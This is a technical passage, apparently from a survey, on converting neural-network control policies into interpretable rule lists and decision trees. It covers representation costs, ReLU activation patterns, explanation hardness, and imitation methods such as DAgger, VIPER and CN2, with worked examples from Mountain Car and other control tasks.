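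Ordering the rules does not always make a policy easier to represent. Suppose a machine should run when an odd number of ten switches are on. The first rule in the list that can ever apply must mention all ten switches. If it left one out, it would cover two states that differ only in that switch but need opposite outputs. The obvious list has 512 rules with ten conditions each, plus a default.

Rivest's theorem also does not limit the number of rules. With 20 thresholds and up to three threshold tests per rule, there are 9,920 possible combinations of tests. A list that used most of them would still count as a list with $k = 3$, but it would be too long to interpret.

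### The cost of single-variable thresholds

Rules that compare each variable separately to a threshold fit slanted boundaries poorly. Suppose the state consists of two numbers $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, and the network pushes left where $y > x$ and right elsewhere. The rules can only approximate this diagonal boundary with a staircase.

Divide the $x$-axis into $n$ equal strips, and give each strip one threshold for $y$, at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip. In each strip, the rules choose the wrong action in two right-angled triangles whose shorter sides are $1/(2n)$. Their combined area is $1/(4n^2)$, so the total over all strips is

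$$n \cdot \frac{1}{4n^2} = \frac{1}{4n}.$$

No other choice of $n$ strips and thresholds gives a smaller area. An error of 1% therefore requires 25 steps, and 0.5% requires 50.

As a list, the 25 steps could be 25 rules of the form "if $x < 0.04$ and $y > 0.02$, push left", "if $x < 0.08$ and $y > 0.06$, push left" and so on, with a default of pushing right. The designer can also use order to get by with one condition per rule:

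1. If $y < 0.02$, push right.
2. Otherwise, if $x < 0.04$, push left.
3. Otherwise, if $y < 0.06$, push right.

Continued in the same way, this list produces exactly the same staircase with shorter rules but twice as many of them, for a total of 50 entries including the default.

A single oblique condition, $y - x > 0$, represents the boundary $y = x$ exactly, which is why Lopez-Miguel and colleagues allow such conditions in ORCAID. However, a weighted sum of ten quantities is much harder to check against physics than a threshold on one quantity.

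### Constant outputs on a grid

Continuous actions raise a similar problem. If every rule outputs a constant, how many rules does a smooth policy need?

Scale the $d$ state variables to run from 0 to 1, and suppose that the policy has a slope of at most $L$ in the max norm. This means that if no variable changes by more than $\delta$, the control output changes by at most $L\delta$. Divide each axis into $m$ equal parts and let each cell's rule output the network's action at the centre of the cell. No state in the cell differs from the centre by more than $1/(2m)$ in any variable, so the error is at most $L/(2m)$. To keep it below $e$, it is enough to take $m = L/(2e)$, rounded up if necessary. The number of cells is then

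$$\left(\frac{L}{2e}\right)^d.$$

With $L = 2$ and $e = 0.1$, that is 10 cells for one state variable and a million for six.

This is an upper bound for grids, and many policies need far fewer rules. If a policy with six state variables responds to only one of them, ten rules are enough. A policy that pushes at full force in the direction of travel has no finite $L$, because its output jumps from one extreme to the other at zero velocity, but two rules reproduce it.

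Some simple policies, however, need a million regions. Suppose the output is twice the average of six variables. Within a box-shaped region, the output varies by a third of the sum of the box's six side lengths. For a constant to be within 0.1 of the output everywhere in the box, that variation can't exceed 0.2, so the sides can add up to at most 0.6. The largest such box has sides of 0.1 and a volume of one millionth. A decision tree with single-variable thresholds has box-shaped regions, so it needs at least a million leaves. A decision list might need fewer rules, because earlier rules can cut pieces out of a later rule's box. If rules can output linear formulas instead of constants, a single rule can represent this policy exactly.

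### The exact rules inside a ReLU network

Many policy networks consist entirely of linear formulas joined together. Their hidden neurons use the *ReLU* function, $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus a constant. A neuron is *active* if $z$ is positive and otherwise outputs 0. Here is a network with one input $s$ and two hidden neurons:

$$f(s) = 2\max(0, s) - 3\max(0, s-1).$$

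One can write it as a list with no loss at all:

1. If $s \le 0$, output 0.
2. Otherwise, if $s \le 1$, output $2s$.
3. Otherwise, output $3 - s$.

Each rule corresponds to one *activation pattern*, a record of which neurons are active. Within a pattern, every neuron outputs either zero or a linear function of the state, so the network's output is linear too. The conditions for a pattern are linear inequalities, so the rules are oblique when the state has several variables. Only three of the four possible patterns for two neurons occur here, because the second neuron is never active without the first.

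*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) proves that every fully connected ReLU network with a linear or logistic output is equivalent to an oblique decision tree. Each level of the tree tests whether one neuron is active, so the depth equals the number of hidden neurons. For discrete actions, the tree needs further tests that compare the logits. Networks with smooth hidden units such as tanh have no such equivalent, because their outputs curve.

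With a very small network, the exact rules are readable. Orfanos and Lelis trained a policy with a single hidden neuron for continuous Mountain Car. The policy has two activation patterns and therefore two linear rules. After dropping the terms that hardly matter, they obtained "if the car is moving left, accelerate left; otherwise accelerate right". This simplification lowered the average return from 92.8 to 92.2, which is still above the 90 needed to solve the task.

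For larger networks the question is how many patterns there are. A network with $N$ hidden neurons has at most $2^N$, but geometry usually sets a lower limit. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches on at a flat boundary, and $N$ flat boundaries divide a space of $d$ dimensions into at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{N}{i}$$

pieces. For 64 neurons and two state variables, as in Mountain Car, that is 2,081. For 64 neurons and 17 state variables, it is about $2 \times 10^{15}$.

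The maximum number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth, but typical networks stay far below it. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) cites results by Hanin and Rolnick showing that, at the start of training, networks of any depth have at most about $N^d$ pieces on average. A line through the state space has only one dimension, so the number of pieces along it is roughly proportional to $N$.

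Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) use this gap in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*. Their algorithm converts a network that picks the highest-scoring action into a decision tree, leaving out any test whose result earlier tests already settle. They show that the tree's size grows polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer, but a polynomial can still be enormous, as the example with 17 variables shows.

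### How many pieces trained policies use

Cohan and colleagues tested whether training creates many small pieces in the states the controller visits often, where fine control is useful. They trained 18 network architectures of 32 to 192 neurons on each of four simulated robots and counted every boundary between pieces that the robot's path through the state space crossed.

Training raised the number of crossings by only about 50% along the path of the finished policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The number of crossings depended mainly on how many neurons the network had and only slightly on its depth. Most of these tasks involve repetitive movements, but a lunar-landing task gave a similar result.

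Researchers trained new networks to imitate the HalfCheetah policies. The copies achieved similar returns, but their paths crossed far fewer boundaries between pieces. A network may therefore contain pieces that its behaviour does not require, and a surrogate could use fewer. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the copies also started from different kinds of random weights.

Orfanos and Lelis ran policies with 32 hidden neurons for 100 episodes on each of eight tasks and recorded from about 190 activation patterns for Swimmer to about 5,000 for BipedalWalker, out of a conceivable 4.3 billion. They suggest pruning the tree to the patterns that occur. The pruned tree still matches the network in every recorded state, but it has no exact rule for a state with a new pattern.

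A complete and exact list of rules is not necessarily interpretable, because even after pruning it can be much larger than the network. HalfCheetah has 17 state variables and six motors, so each linear rule needs $6 \times 18 = 108$ numbers for its outputs. The policy used about 2,000 patterns, so the rules need about 220,000 numbers, not counting their conditions. If the network's 32 neurons form a single layer, it has 774 weights and constants.

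A smaller network limits the number of rules from the start, since six hidden neurons allow at most 64 patterns. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, policies of this size had an average return of 3,715, compared with 3,749 for the pruned 32-neuron policies. The gap was much larger on HalfCheetah (7,740 against 11,428).

One rule per pattern can also produce redundant rules, because different patterns may have the same output formula. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives the example of a network with six hidden neurons that computes $\max(-y, \min(0, -x))$. It has seven activation patterns but only three linear formulas. Counts of "linear regions" are therefore not always comparable. The paper identifies six definitions in common use, which give four different totals for this network.

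Counting the pieces is hard in general. For networks with one hidden layer, Stargalla and colleagues prove that an exact count is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether there is more than one piece. No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems in a time that grows only polynomially with their size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Engineers therefore can't rely on a fast general method to check whether a deep network is just one linear formula. These results concern the worst case, though, and more than a dozen published algorithms count or list the pieces of particular networks.

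### How order changes what a rule means

In a decision list, the fourth rule applies only where its own condition holds and the first three fail:

$$f_4 \wedge \neg f_1 \wedge \neg f_2 \wedge \neg f_3.$$

A rule in a rule list applies only when every earlier rule fails. If each earlier rule joins two conditions with "and", each can fail in two ways, so describing the fourth rule's region without reference to the other rules involves $2^3 = 8$ combinations of failed conditions. For the tenth rule, there are $2^9 = 512$. Many of these combinations are usually impossible or redundant, but the full description still tends to be much longer than the rule itself.

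This matters when someone asks where a rule applies or why the controller acted as it did, but not when they only want to know what the controller does in one particular state.

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, show that the rule that decides may not give the simplest reason. One of their examples, translated into driving, looks like this:

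1. If the road is icy and the car is fast, brake.
2. Otherwise, if the gap ahead is not short, accelerate.
3. Otherwise, brake.

Suppose the road is icy, the car is fast and the gap is short. Rule 1 applies, so ice and speed are sufficient reasons for braking. But the short gap is also sufficient by itself, even though Rule 1 does not mention it. A short gap rules out the only rule that accelerates, so the car would brake at any speed, even on a dry road.

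Ignatiev and Marques-Silva define an *abductive explanation* as a minimal set of variables whose present values guarantee the output. In this state, ice and speed together form one such explanation, and the gap alone forms another. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of variables whose values can be changed to get a different output. Here, the gap must be longer and either the ice or the speed must also change. An engineer who read only rule 1 might expect the car to accelerate as soon as the road was dry, but the gap alone would keep the output the same.

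### The difficulty of finding minimal explanations

For a decision tree, a computer can find an abductive explanation quickly. It starts with every variable fixed at its current value and tries to release them one at a time. After each release, it checks whether the values still fixed exclude every leaf with a different output. This check is easy because only one path leads to each leaf.

For decision lists, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that no algorithm can find an abductive explanation in polynomial time unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP has a fast solution. This is partly because even deciding whether a list ever produces a given output is NP-complete. A logical puzzle made of "or" statements that must all be true can be turned into a decision list. Each statement becomes a rule that outputs "brake" if every part of the statement is false, and the default is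 "accelerate". The list accelerates in exactly the states that solve the puzzle, so a fast way to check whether a list ever accelerates would also be a fast way to check whether such a puzzle has a solution.

The proof needs only true-or-false variables, which thresholds can imitate, so the result also applies to rule lists for control. They also prove that unordered rule sets are no easier to explain. A list can be more compact than a tree, as it was for the machine with nine sensors, but an analyst may have to work harder to extract a short reason from it.

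Ignatiev and Marques-Silva showed that the task is manageable in practice by translating it into a form suitable for a *SAT solver*, a program that searches for values of true-or-false variables that make a formula true. They used CN2, the rule learner mentioned earlier, to train 360 decision lists on 72 classification datasets, with between 6 and 2,055 rules per list. On a laptop with a limit of 30 minutes per list, their program found every abductive and contrastive explanation for every example in every dataset.

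Most examples had only one abductive explanation. The average length ranged from 1 to 15.8 conditions across datasets, so some decisions have no short explanation. These lists classified data rather than controlling a system, but a surrogate with 10 or 20 rules is smaller, so the time needed to compute explanations is unlikely to be an obstacle.

Whether lists or unordered sets give shorter explanations seems to depend on how accurate the model has to be. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) compares the two on model size and explanation size. Unordered sets did better when the model had to fit its training data perfectly, whereas lists did better when the designer gave up some accuracy for a smaller model. Designers of policy surrogates usually make that trade-off.

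### States, memory and inputs

The calculations above treat all states alike, but a controller visits some far more often than others. The staircase with 25 steps is wrong on 1% of the square, and all of its errors are in the band where $x$ and $y$ differ by less than 0.02. If the system never enters that band, the staircase makes no errors. But some controllers hold a system near the boundary between two actions. The band covers about 4% of the square, so a system that stayed in it and visited all the states there equally often would get the wrong action about a quarter of the time. Wrong actions can also lead the system into other states, where the rules may be less accurate.

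A rule list also has no memory, so it always gives the same output for the same input. If a Mountain Car controller could observe only the position, no list could distinguish a car rolling left through −0.5 from one rolling right, however many rules it had. A network with internal memory could infer the direction from the previous position. A designer can give the list the same information by adding the previous position as an input, since the change in position in one step is the velocity.

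Similarly, Orfanos and Lelis use one type of policy whose formulas include a sum over the last five states. They also point out that programs translated from ReLU networks cannot contain loops, such as "while not facing a wall, move to the right".

The theorems also do not account for what the inputs mean. A condition on one pixel of a camera image and "the velocity is above 0" each count as one condition, but an engineer can check only the second against physics. Well-chosen variables can also shorten the list. If $x$ is a car's stopping distance and $y$ is the distance to an obstacle, the designer can add the safety margin $y - x$ as an input. The diagonal boundary then needs only one threshold, on a quantity drivers already think about. The sum $x + 10v$ from the earlier Mountain Car condition has no everyday meaning.

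## Why a close copy can still control badly

Researchers usually fit a surrogate to states that came up while the network was in control. Once the rules take over, their actions determine which states come up next, and some of these may be unlike anything in the data.

Suppose a network keeps a car in its lane and never lets it stray more than 20 centimetres from the centre. A short list could imitate it like this:

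1. If the car is 5 to 20 centimetres left of centre, steer 1 degree right.
2. Otherwise, if it is 5 to 20 centimetres right of centre, steer 1 degree left.
3. Otherwise, steer straight.

This list may agree closely with the network in the recorded states. But if 1 degree is slightly too little in a crosswind, the car drifts out to 30 centimetres, where neither correction applies, and the list steers straight until the car leaves the lane. The network might well have steered back, but the data contain no example of it doing so because the car never drifted that far under the network's control.

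*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) calls the problem *covariate shift*, a difference between the states a copy trains on and the states it produces in use.

### The bound for plain copying

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the length of the episode. Their result uses costs instead of rewards. An episode has $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the share of states in which the surrogate and the network choose different actions, measured on the states that the network visits. Then

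$$J(\text{surrogate}) \le J(\text{network}) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

Until the first disagreement, the surrogate takes the same actions as the network and so produces the same states. The chance that the first disagreement comes at a given step is therefore at most the surrogate's error rate at that step, and these rates add up to $T\varepsilon$ over the episode. After a disagreement there is no guarantee, so each of the at most $T$ remaining steps could add 1 unit of extra cost. Multiplying $T\varepsilon$ by $T$ gives the bound.

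Mountain Car without discounting fits this description, with a cost of 1 per step and at most 200 steps. If the surrogate has an error rate of 1%, the bound on the extra cost is $200^2 \times 0.01 = 400$. But no episode can cost more than 200, so the bound guarantees nothing. It becomes informative only when the error rate is below $1/T$, or 0.5%. The bound guarantees an extra cost of at most 2 only if the surrogate disagrees with the network in no more than one state out of 20,000.

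Errors really can compound this way. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. If the items are zeros and ones, a single error can make every later prediction wrong until another error cancels it. The expected number of wrong predictions is

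$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

With $T = 200$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 76. If the model always received the correct previous item, it would make only 2 errors.

These are worst cases, and many systems recover from small errors by themselves. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) revisits the belief that plain copying needs an amount of data that grows with the square of the episode length.

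### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works as follows:

1. Let the network control the system, record the states and its actions, and fit a surrogate.
2. Let the surrogate control the system and record the states it reaches.
3. Compute the network's action in each of these states.
4. Add the new states and actions to the old data, and fit a new surrogate to everything.
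5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the surrogate that does best in validation.

In the lane example, the second round would produce states 30 centimetres from the centre and the network's steering angles there. The next list could then include a rule for those states.

Early surrogates can be so poor that they reach states no later surrogate will visit. DAgger can therefore let the network choose some of the actions during data collection, less often in each round. Ross and colleagues found that the simple version, in which the network chooses all the actions in the first round and none after that, often performs best.

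The guarantee for DAgger depends on a number $u$, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the network takes over immediately afterwards. If the surrogate has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ on the states that *it* visits, then

$$J(\text{surrogate}) \le J(\text{network}) + uT\varepsilon.$$

To prove this, we start with an episode that the network controls throughout, and hand over one more step at a time to the surrogate. On average, a handover changes the action with probability $\varepsilon$, and each change adds at most $u$ to the cost. The expected increase in cost over all $T$ handovers is therefore at most $uT\varepsilon$.

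With $T = 200$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $u = 1$, the extra cost is at most 2, compared with the bound of 400 for plain copying. However, the two error rates are measured on different states, and a short list that has to cover recoveries as well as normal driving may be wrong more often, even though it controls better. If it were wrong in 5% of the states it visits, the bound would still be 10.

The value of $u$ matters more, and it is small when the network can correct a wrong action within a few steps. If one wrong action can send a car over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is 400 again.

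DAgger's theorem also requires the fitting algorithm to minimise a bounded, strongly convex loss (roughly, a bowl-shaped function with a single lowest point) that is at least as large as the error rate. With unlimited data in each round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the surrogates satisfies the bound up to an added constant, with $\varepsilon$ replaced by the average loss of the best single surrogate on the states from all rounds. With limited data, the theorem requires a number of rounds proportional to $u^2T^2$.

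Thresholds and if-then branches do not give a convex loss, so the theorem does not strictly cover rules or trees. Researchers use DAgger for them anyway. For example, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to distil policies into decision trees.

### How 99% agreement can lose the task

A surrogate can also fail without reaching an unfamiliar state. For example, a delivery robot might travel down a corridor that is clear for 99 steps and has a person ahead at the 100th, so that there are only two states, "clear" and "person ahead". The network drives on the left when the corridor is clear, although the right would be just as good, and stops when a person is ahead. The robot earns 100 points if it stops for the person and nothing if it doesn't.

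One surrogate drives on the left in all 99 clear steps but fails to stop, so it agrees with the network 99% of the time but earns 0. Another always stops but drives on the right in 20 randomly chosen clear steps. It earns 100, even though it agrees with the network only 80% of the time.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, give an equation that makes this precise. Let $V(s)$ be the network's expected return from state $s$, and let $Q(s,a)$ be its action values. The return that the surrogate loses is exactly

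$$\sum_{t} \operatorname{E}\bigl[V(s_t) - Q(s_t, \hat a_t)\bigr],$$

where $\hat a_t$ is the surrogate's action at step $t$ and the average is over the states that the surrogate visits. Driving on the right contributes nothing to this sum, while failing to stop contributes 100.

They also construct a task in which the closer copy earns nothing. The agent starts in the middle of a long corridor. A side exit near the left end leads to a reward of $T$, and the right end has a reward slightly smaller than $T$. The network goes left and takes the side exit. A copy that always goes left agrees with the network in every state on its path except the one at the exit, where it walks past and earns nothing. A copy that always goes right disagrees with the network almost everywhere but collects nearly the full reward.

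### VIPER

Bastani and colleagues used this idea in VIPER, their method for fitting decision trees. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, had already extended interactive imitation to use the costs of actions. VIPER follows the same steps as DAgger but adds a weight to each state:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

When the network takes the action with the highest value, a state's weight is the gap between its best and worst action values. If pushing left is worth −90 and pushing right is worth −110, the weight is 20. If the values are −90 and −91, the weight is 1.

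In each round, VIPER runs the current tree, labels the states it reaches with the network's actions and adds them to the data. It then samples a training set from the data, with each state's probability proportional to its weight, and fits a new tree to this set with CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm. After the last round, VIPER returns the tree that did best in validation.

The main theorem has the form

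$$J(\text{surrogate}) \le J(\text{network}) + T\varepsilon_w,$$

plus a term that does not grow with $T$ except for logarithmic factors. Here $\varepsilon_w$ is the training error after multiplying each error by the weight of its state. Suppose a surrogate is wrong in 1% of states over 200 steps, and a wrong action can cost up to 50 in the worst state. DAgger's bound is then $50 \times 200 \times 0.01 = 100$, wherever the errors occur. If they occur only in states with a weight of 0.1, the main term of the weighted bound is $200 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.2$.

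Bastani and colleagues prove the theorem for a related algorithm, Q-DAgger, which minimises a convex loss. The guarantee does not cover VIPER, because CART, the algorithm VIPER uses to fit its trees, does not minimise a convex loss.

In the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger without weights needed 7,967. Each leaf is one rule, so these trees correspond to 385 and 3,984 rules. Weighting made the tree much smaller, but 385 rules are still far too many for a person to hold in mind. On HalfCheetah, a tree with 9,757 nodes earned 4,014 points, compared with 4,189 for the network. In a cart-pole task, where the controller balances a pole on a moving cart, a single condition was enough for a perfect score.

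The weights depend on the value of the worst action, even if the surrogate would never choose it. If three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and −50, the state has a weight of 60, but choosing the second-best action instead of the best lowers the value by only 0.1. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026), which fits a tree to a policy for running an overloaded language-model service, instead uses the difference in value between the tree's action and the best one.

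VIPER also needs action values. A DQN estimates them, but many policy networks do not. For networks trained by policy gradients, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability as its value. This is justified only if the policy is optimal for an objective with an entropy bonus. With ordinary policy gradients, VIPER may give a state a large weight simply because the controller visited it often.

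*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) trains a simple softmax model using the *advantage*, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, and a term that rewards agreement with the network. This makes the model concentrate on important actions. But the method collects data from the network only once, so it doesn't correct for the new states the model reaches.

### Training soft rules on reward

The alternative is to train rules on reward. Gradient methods such as PPO cannot adjust an ordinary threshold, because a tiny change in it usually leaves every action in the data the same. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with soft conditions. Each condition has a value between 0 and 1:

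$$\mu(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\beta \cdot s - \varphi)}}.$$

Here $\beta \cdot s$ is a weighted sum of the state variables, $\varphi$ is the threshold, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the value rises near it. In a soft rule list, the first rule contributes a share $\mu_1$ of the output, and the rest of the list contributes $1-\mu_1$. Suppose a list has one rule, which goes left with probability 0.9, and a default, which goes left with probability 0.2. When $\mu_1 = 0.45$, the list goes left with probability $0.45 \times 0.9 + 0.55 \times 0.2 = 0.515$.

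Silva and colleagues trained these lists with PPO, after comparing policy gradients with Q-learning on a small chain of four states. Q-learning could settle at any of five thresholds, only one of them correct, while the policy gradient could settle at only one, which was close to the correct value.

A soft list isn't readable, because every rule has some influence in every state. To harden it, Silva and colleagues keep only the variable with the largest weight in each condition, turn the condition into an ordinary threshold and replace each output with its most likely action. Hardening can change the policy. In the state above, the soft list slightly favours left, but a value of 0.45 is below one half, so the hardened list uses the default and moves right. Dropping variables can change the policy further. For example, the condition $0.6x + 0.5y > 0.3$ becomes $x > 0.5$, which fails for $x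 = 0.4$ and $y = 0.6$ even though the original condition holds.

The loss was small in some tasks and severe in others. The table shows average returns for the best models of each type, including an ordinary tree fitted to the actions of the best-performing model in each task.

| Policy | Cart-pole | Lunar lander | Wildfire tracking | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |
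| Soft rule list | 500 | 84.5 | −32.3 | 11.3 |
| Hardened rule list | 414.4 | −78.4 | −39.8 | 0.7 |
| Hardened tree | 499.5 | −88 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Copied tree | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |

Silva and colleagues describe their hardened trees as competitive with the best networks, which is true on cart-pole and wildfire tracking, but the trees do far worse than the network on lunar lander. The return of a soft list is therefore weak evidence of how well the hardened list, which is the one a person will read, performs.

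The copied trees did worse than the hardened policies in all four tasks. But the trees were simply fitted to recorded states and actions, without DAgger's extra rounds or VIPER's weights, so the experiment doesn't show that direct training is better than copying with either method.

### Learning a tree by asking questions

Making the network itself act like a tree during training avoids the hardening step. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) does this by changing the task's Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of its states, actions, transitions and rewards. The modified MDP adds actions that query the state.

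In Mountain Car, the agent would begin each decision with only the limits on the velocity (−0.07 to 0.07) and the position (−1.2 to 0.6). It could test whether the velocity is above 0. If it is, the lower limit on the velocity rises to 0, and the agent may push right or run another test. Each test carries a small penalty, which discourages large trees. After each push, the limits return to their original values.

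The policy network receives only these limits as input, not the state itself, so it must act the same way whenever the answers have been the same. To extract a tree that matches the network's policy exactly, one starts with the widest limits, looks up the network's choice, and follows both possible answers to each question until every branch ends in an ordinary action.

Ordinary Q-learning needs one change to work here. After a push, the agent always sees the widest limits next, and these contain no information about how good the new state is. Topin and colleagues therefore estimate the future return from the agent's next ordinary action. A second network, which receives the full state, provides this estimate only during training.

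The new method was compared with VIPER in three small tasks. Both methods reached perfect or nearly perfect returns in cart-pole and in a task about making items in the right order. In the ordering task, the new method's trees had an average depth of about 4, compared with about 6 for VIPER's.

The third task shows why a good short policy may not be a close copy. A car drives 50 units along a road with three lanes. The first lane gives 10% less reward per unit, while each pothole in the other two subtracts 5 points. An expert can weave between the potholes and score almost 50. A shallow tree can't represent all their positions, so a tree that imitates the expert hits many of them. A tree that always stays in the first lane scores about 45, although it seldom agrees with the expert. When Topin and colleagues limited the tree's depth, their method used the first lane where it could not avoid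 the potholes, and it scored higher than VIPER. They designed the road so that pruning the best large tree would not produce the best small one, which makes it a favourable test for their method.

### Recent comparisons

Later work mostly supports direct training for small trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are smaller than DAgger's but not optimal for their size. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) describes iterative bounding as significantly better than VIPER, especially for small trees. *SPOT* (2025) also recommends optimising trees for return instead of relying on a teacher, but notes that methods with soft conditions do not guarantee the best tree.

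The benefit of VIPER's weights is less certain than the Pong result suggests. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) compares VIPER with a DAgger-like method and with SYMPOL, which trains trees directly. It finds that trees small enough to interpret perform no better with VIPER's sampling than with DAgger's. The results are compatible because Bastani and colleagues measured how large a tree had to be to reach a given score in one game.

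Large copies can do well. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) permits up to 1,024 leaves and reports returns similar to the network's in most tasks. The copies did much worse on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, another simulated walker, probably because even 1,024 leaves were too few. On a lunar-landing task, the copy did better than its network, perhaps because the network had overfitted.

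For Mountain Car, the copied trees grew to as many as 340 leaves, although three rules are enough for a sensible policy. A copy reproduces details of the network that the task does not require. Training directly on reward does not guarantee a tidy policy either. The Mountain Car list that Shahnazari and colleagues evolved this way had rules that could never apply.

### What a fidelity figure should include

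A figure such as "99% agreement" is hard to interpret without knowing which states it was measured on. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) measures fidelity on 20,000 held-out examples. If such examples all come from episodes that the network controlled, the tree can score high and still make frequent errors in the states it reaches when it is in control. Reports should therefore give the error on both the states the network reaches and the states the surrogate reaches.

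For discrete actions, the error should be the share of states where the rule list's action differs from the network's, preferably alongside the value lost by those differences. For continuous actions, the error should be in the units of the control output and include the largest errors as well as the average, because one large steering error can matter more than many small ones.

Neither kind of error is a substitute for measuring the return. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found with ORCAID that a lower error does not always mean a higher return, and value estimates may also be wrong. To measure the return, the surrogate has to control the system in the exact form that people will read, after any hardening or pruning. The report should give the surrogate's return next to the network's, using the same starting states for both.

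## Experiments with rule lists for discrete actions

In 2021, Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues fitted an ordered list of rules to a network that plays a Mario game, then used the rules to play the game. Their paper, *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, covers most of the choices involved in fitting a rule list to a discrete-action policy.

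### How CN2 builds a list

Coppens and colleagues started from CN2, which learns one rule at a time from recorded states and the actions that go with them. To find a rule, it uses a *beam search*:

1. Start with a condition that holds in every state.
2. Add one test, such as "there is a brick ahead", in every possible way.
3. Score the resulting conditions and keep the best few.
4. Add another test to each of these, and continue up to a maximum length.

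The condition with the best score from any round becomes the rule, and its output is the most common action among the states it covers. CN2 then removes those states from the data and searches the rest for the next rule. It stops when too few states remain or when it finds no further significant rule.

The score is *weighted relative accuracy*. Suppose the data contain $N$ states, of which $P$ have the rule's action. The rule covers $n$ states, and $p$ of those have its action. Then

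$$\mathrm{WRA} = \frac{n}{N}\left(\frac{p}{n} - \frac{P}{N}\right).$$

The fraction in front rewards rules that cover many states. The bracket measures how much more common the action is inside the region than in the data as a whole. Suppose the network jumps in 400 of 1,000 states. A rule for jumping that covers 200 states and is right in 160 of them scores $0.2 \times (0.8 - 0.4) = 0.08$. A rule that covers 20 states and is always right scores $0.02 \times (1 - 0.4) = 0.012$. A rule that predicts jumping in every state scores 0.

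Other rule miners treat each action separately. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) runs the rule learner RIPPER twice per action, once to learn when to take the action and once to learn when to avoid it. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) also collects conditions for each action and weights each condition based on how often it occurs. If a state matches none of the conditions, the method uses the distance between states to choose an action, whereas a decision list would use its default rule.

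### Several correct actions per state

Ordinary CN2 needs exactly one correct action for each state. In many states, though, two actions are about equally good, and the network's choice between them does not matter. A rule learner that has to reproduce these choices will add rules for them.

Coppens and colleagues therefore gave each state a set of acceptable actions. An action belongs to the set if its probability is at least 90% of the most likely action's probability:

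$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \{a : \pi(a \mid s) \ge 0.9 \max_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\}.$$

If the network assigns a probability of 0.40 to jumping, 0.37 to going right and 0.23 to standing still, the cut-off is 0.36. Jumping and going right then both count as correct, so a rule that covers this state may output either.

The score needs a small correction because the usual counting method would treat a state with two acceptable actions as both a positive and a negative example for one rule. In the set-valued version, $n$ and $N$ count each state once, as a positive example if the rule's action is in the state's set of acceptable actions and as a negative example otherwise.

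*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses if-then rules to approximate networks that manage radio equipment, for instance by choosing which antenna beam to use. The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the rules have to match the network's probabilities. This preserves more information about the network than matching only a set of acceptable actions, but gives the algorithm less freedom to simplify.

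### When equal probabilities mean equal quality

The 90% threshold makes sense only if actions with similar probabilities have similar values. With ordinary policy gradients, probabilities also depend on how often a state came up in training. Coppens and colleagues avoided this problem by training their network with Bootstrapped Dual Policy Iteration (BDPI), which Steckelmacher, Plisnier and colleagues introduced in *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Off-Policy Critics* (2019).

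BDPI combines an actor with several critics, 16 in most of the original experiments. Each critic estimates the action values of the best possible policy. After each update of the critics, the actor's probabilities move a small step towards each critic's favourite action:

$$\pi(s) \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,\pi(s) + \lambda\, g_i(s),$$

where $g_i(s)$ puts all the probability on the action that critic $i$ rates highest. Over many updates, an action's probability approaches the share of critics that rate it best. Steckelmacher and colleagues interpret this as the probability that the action is optimal.

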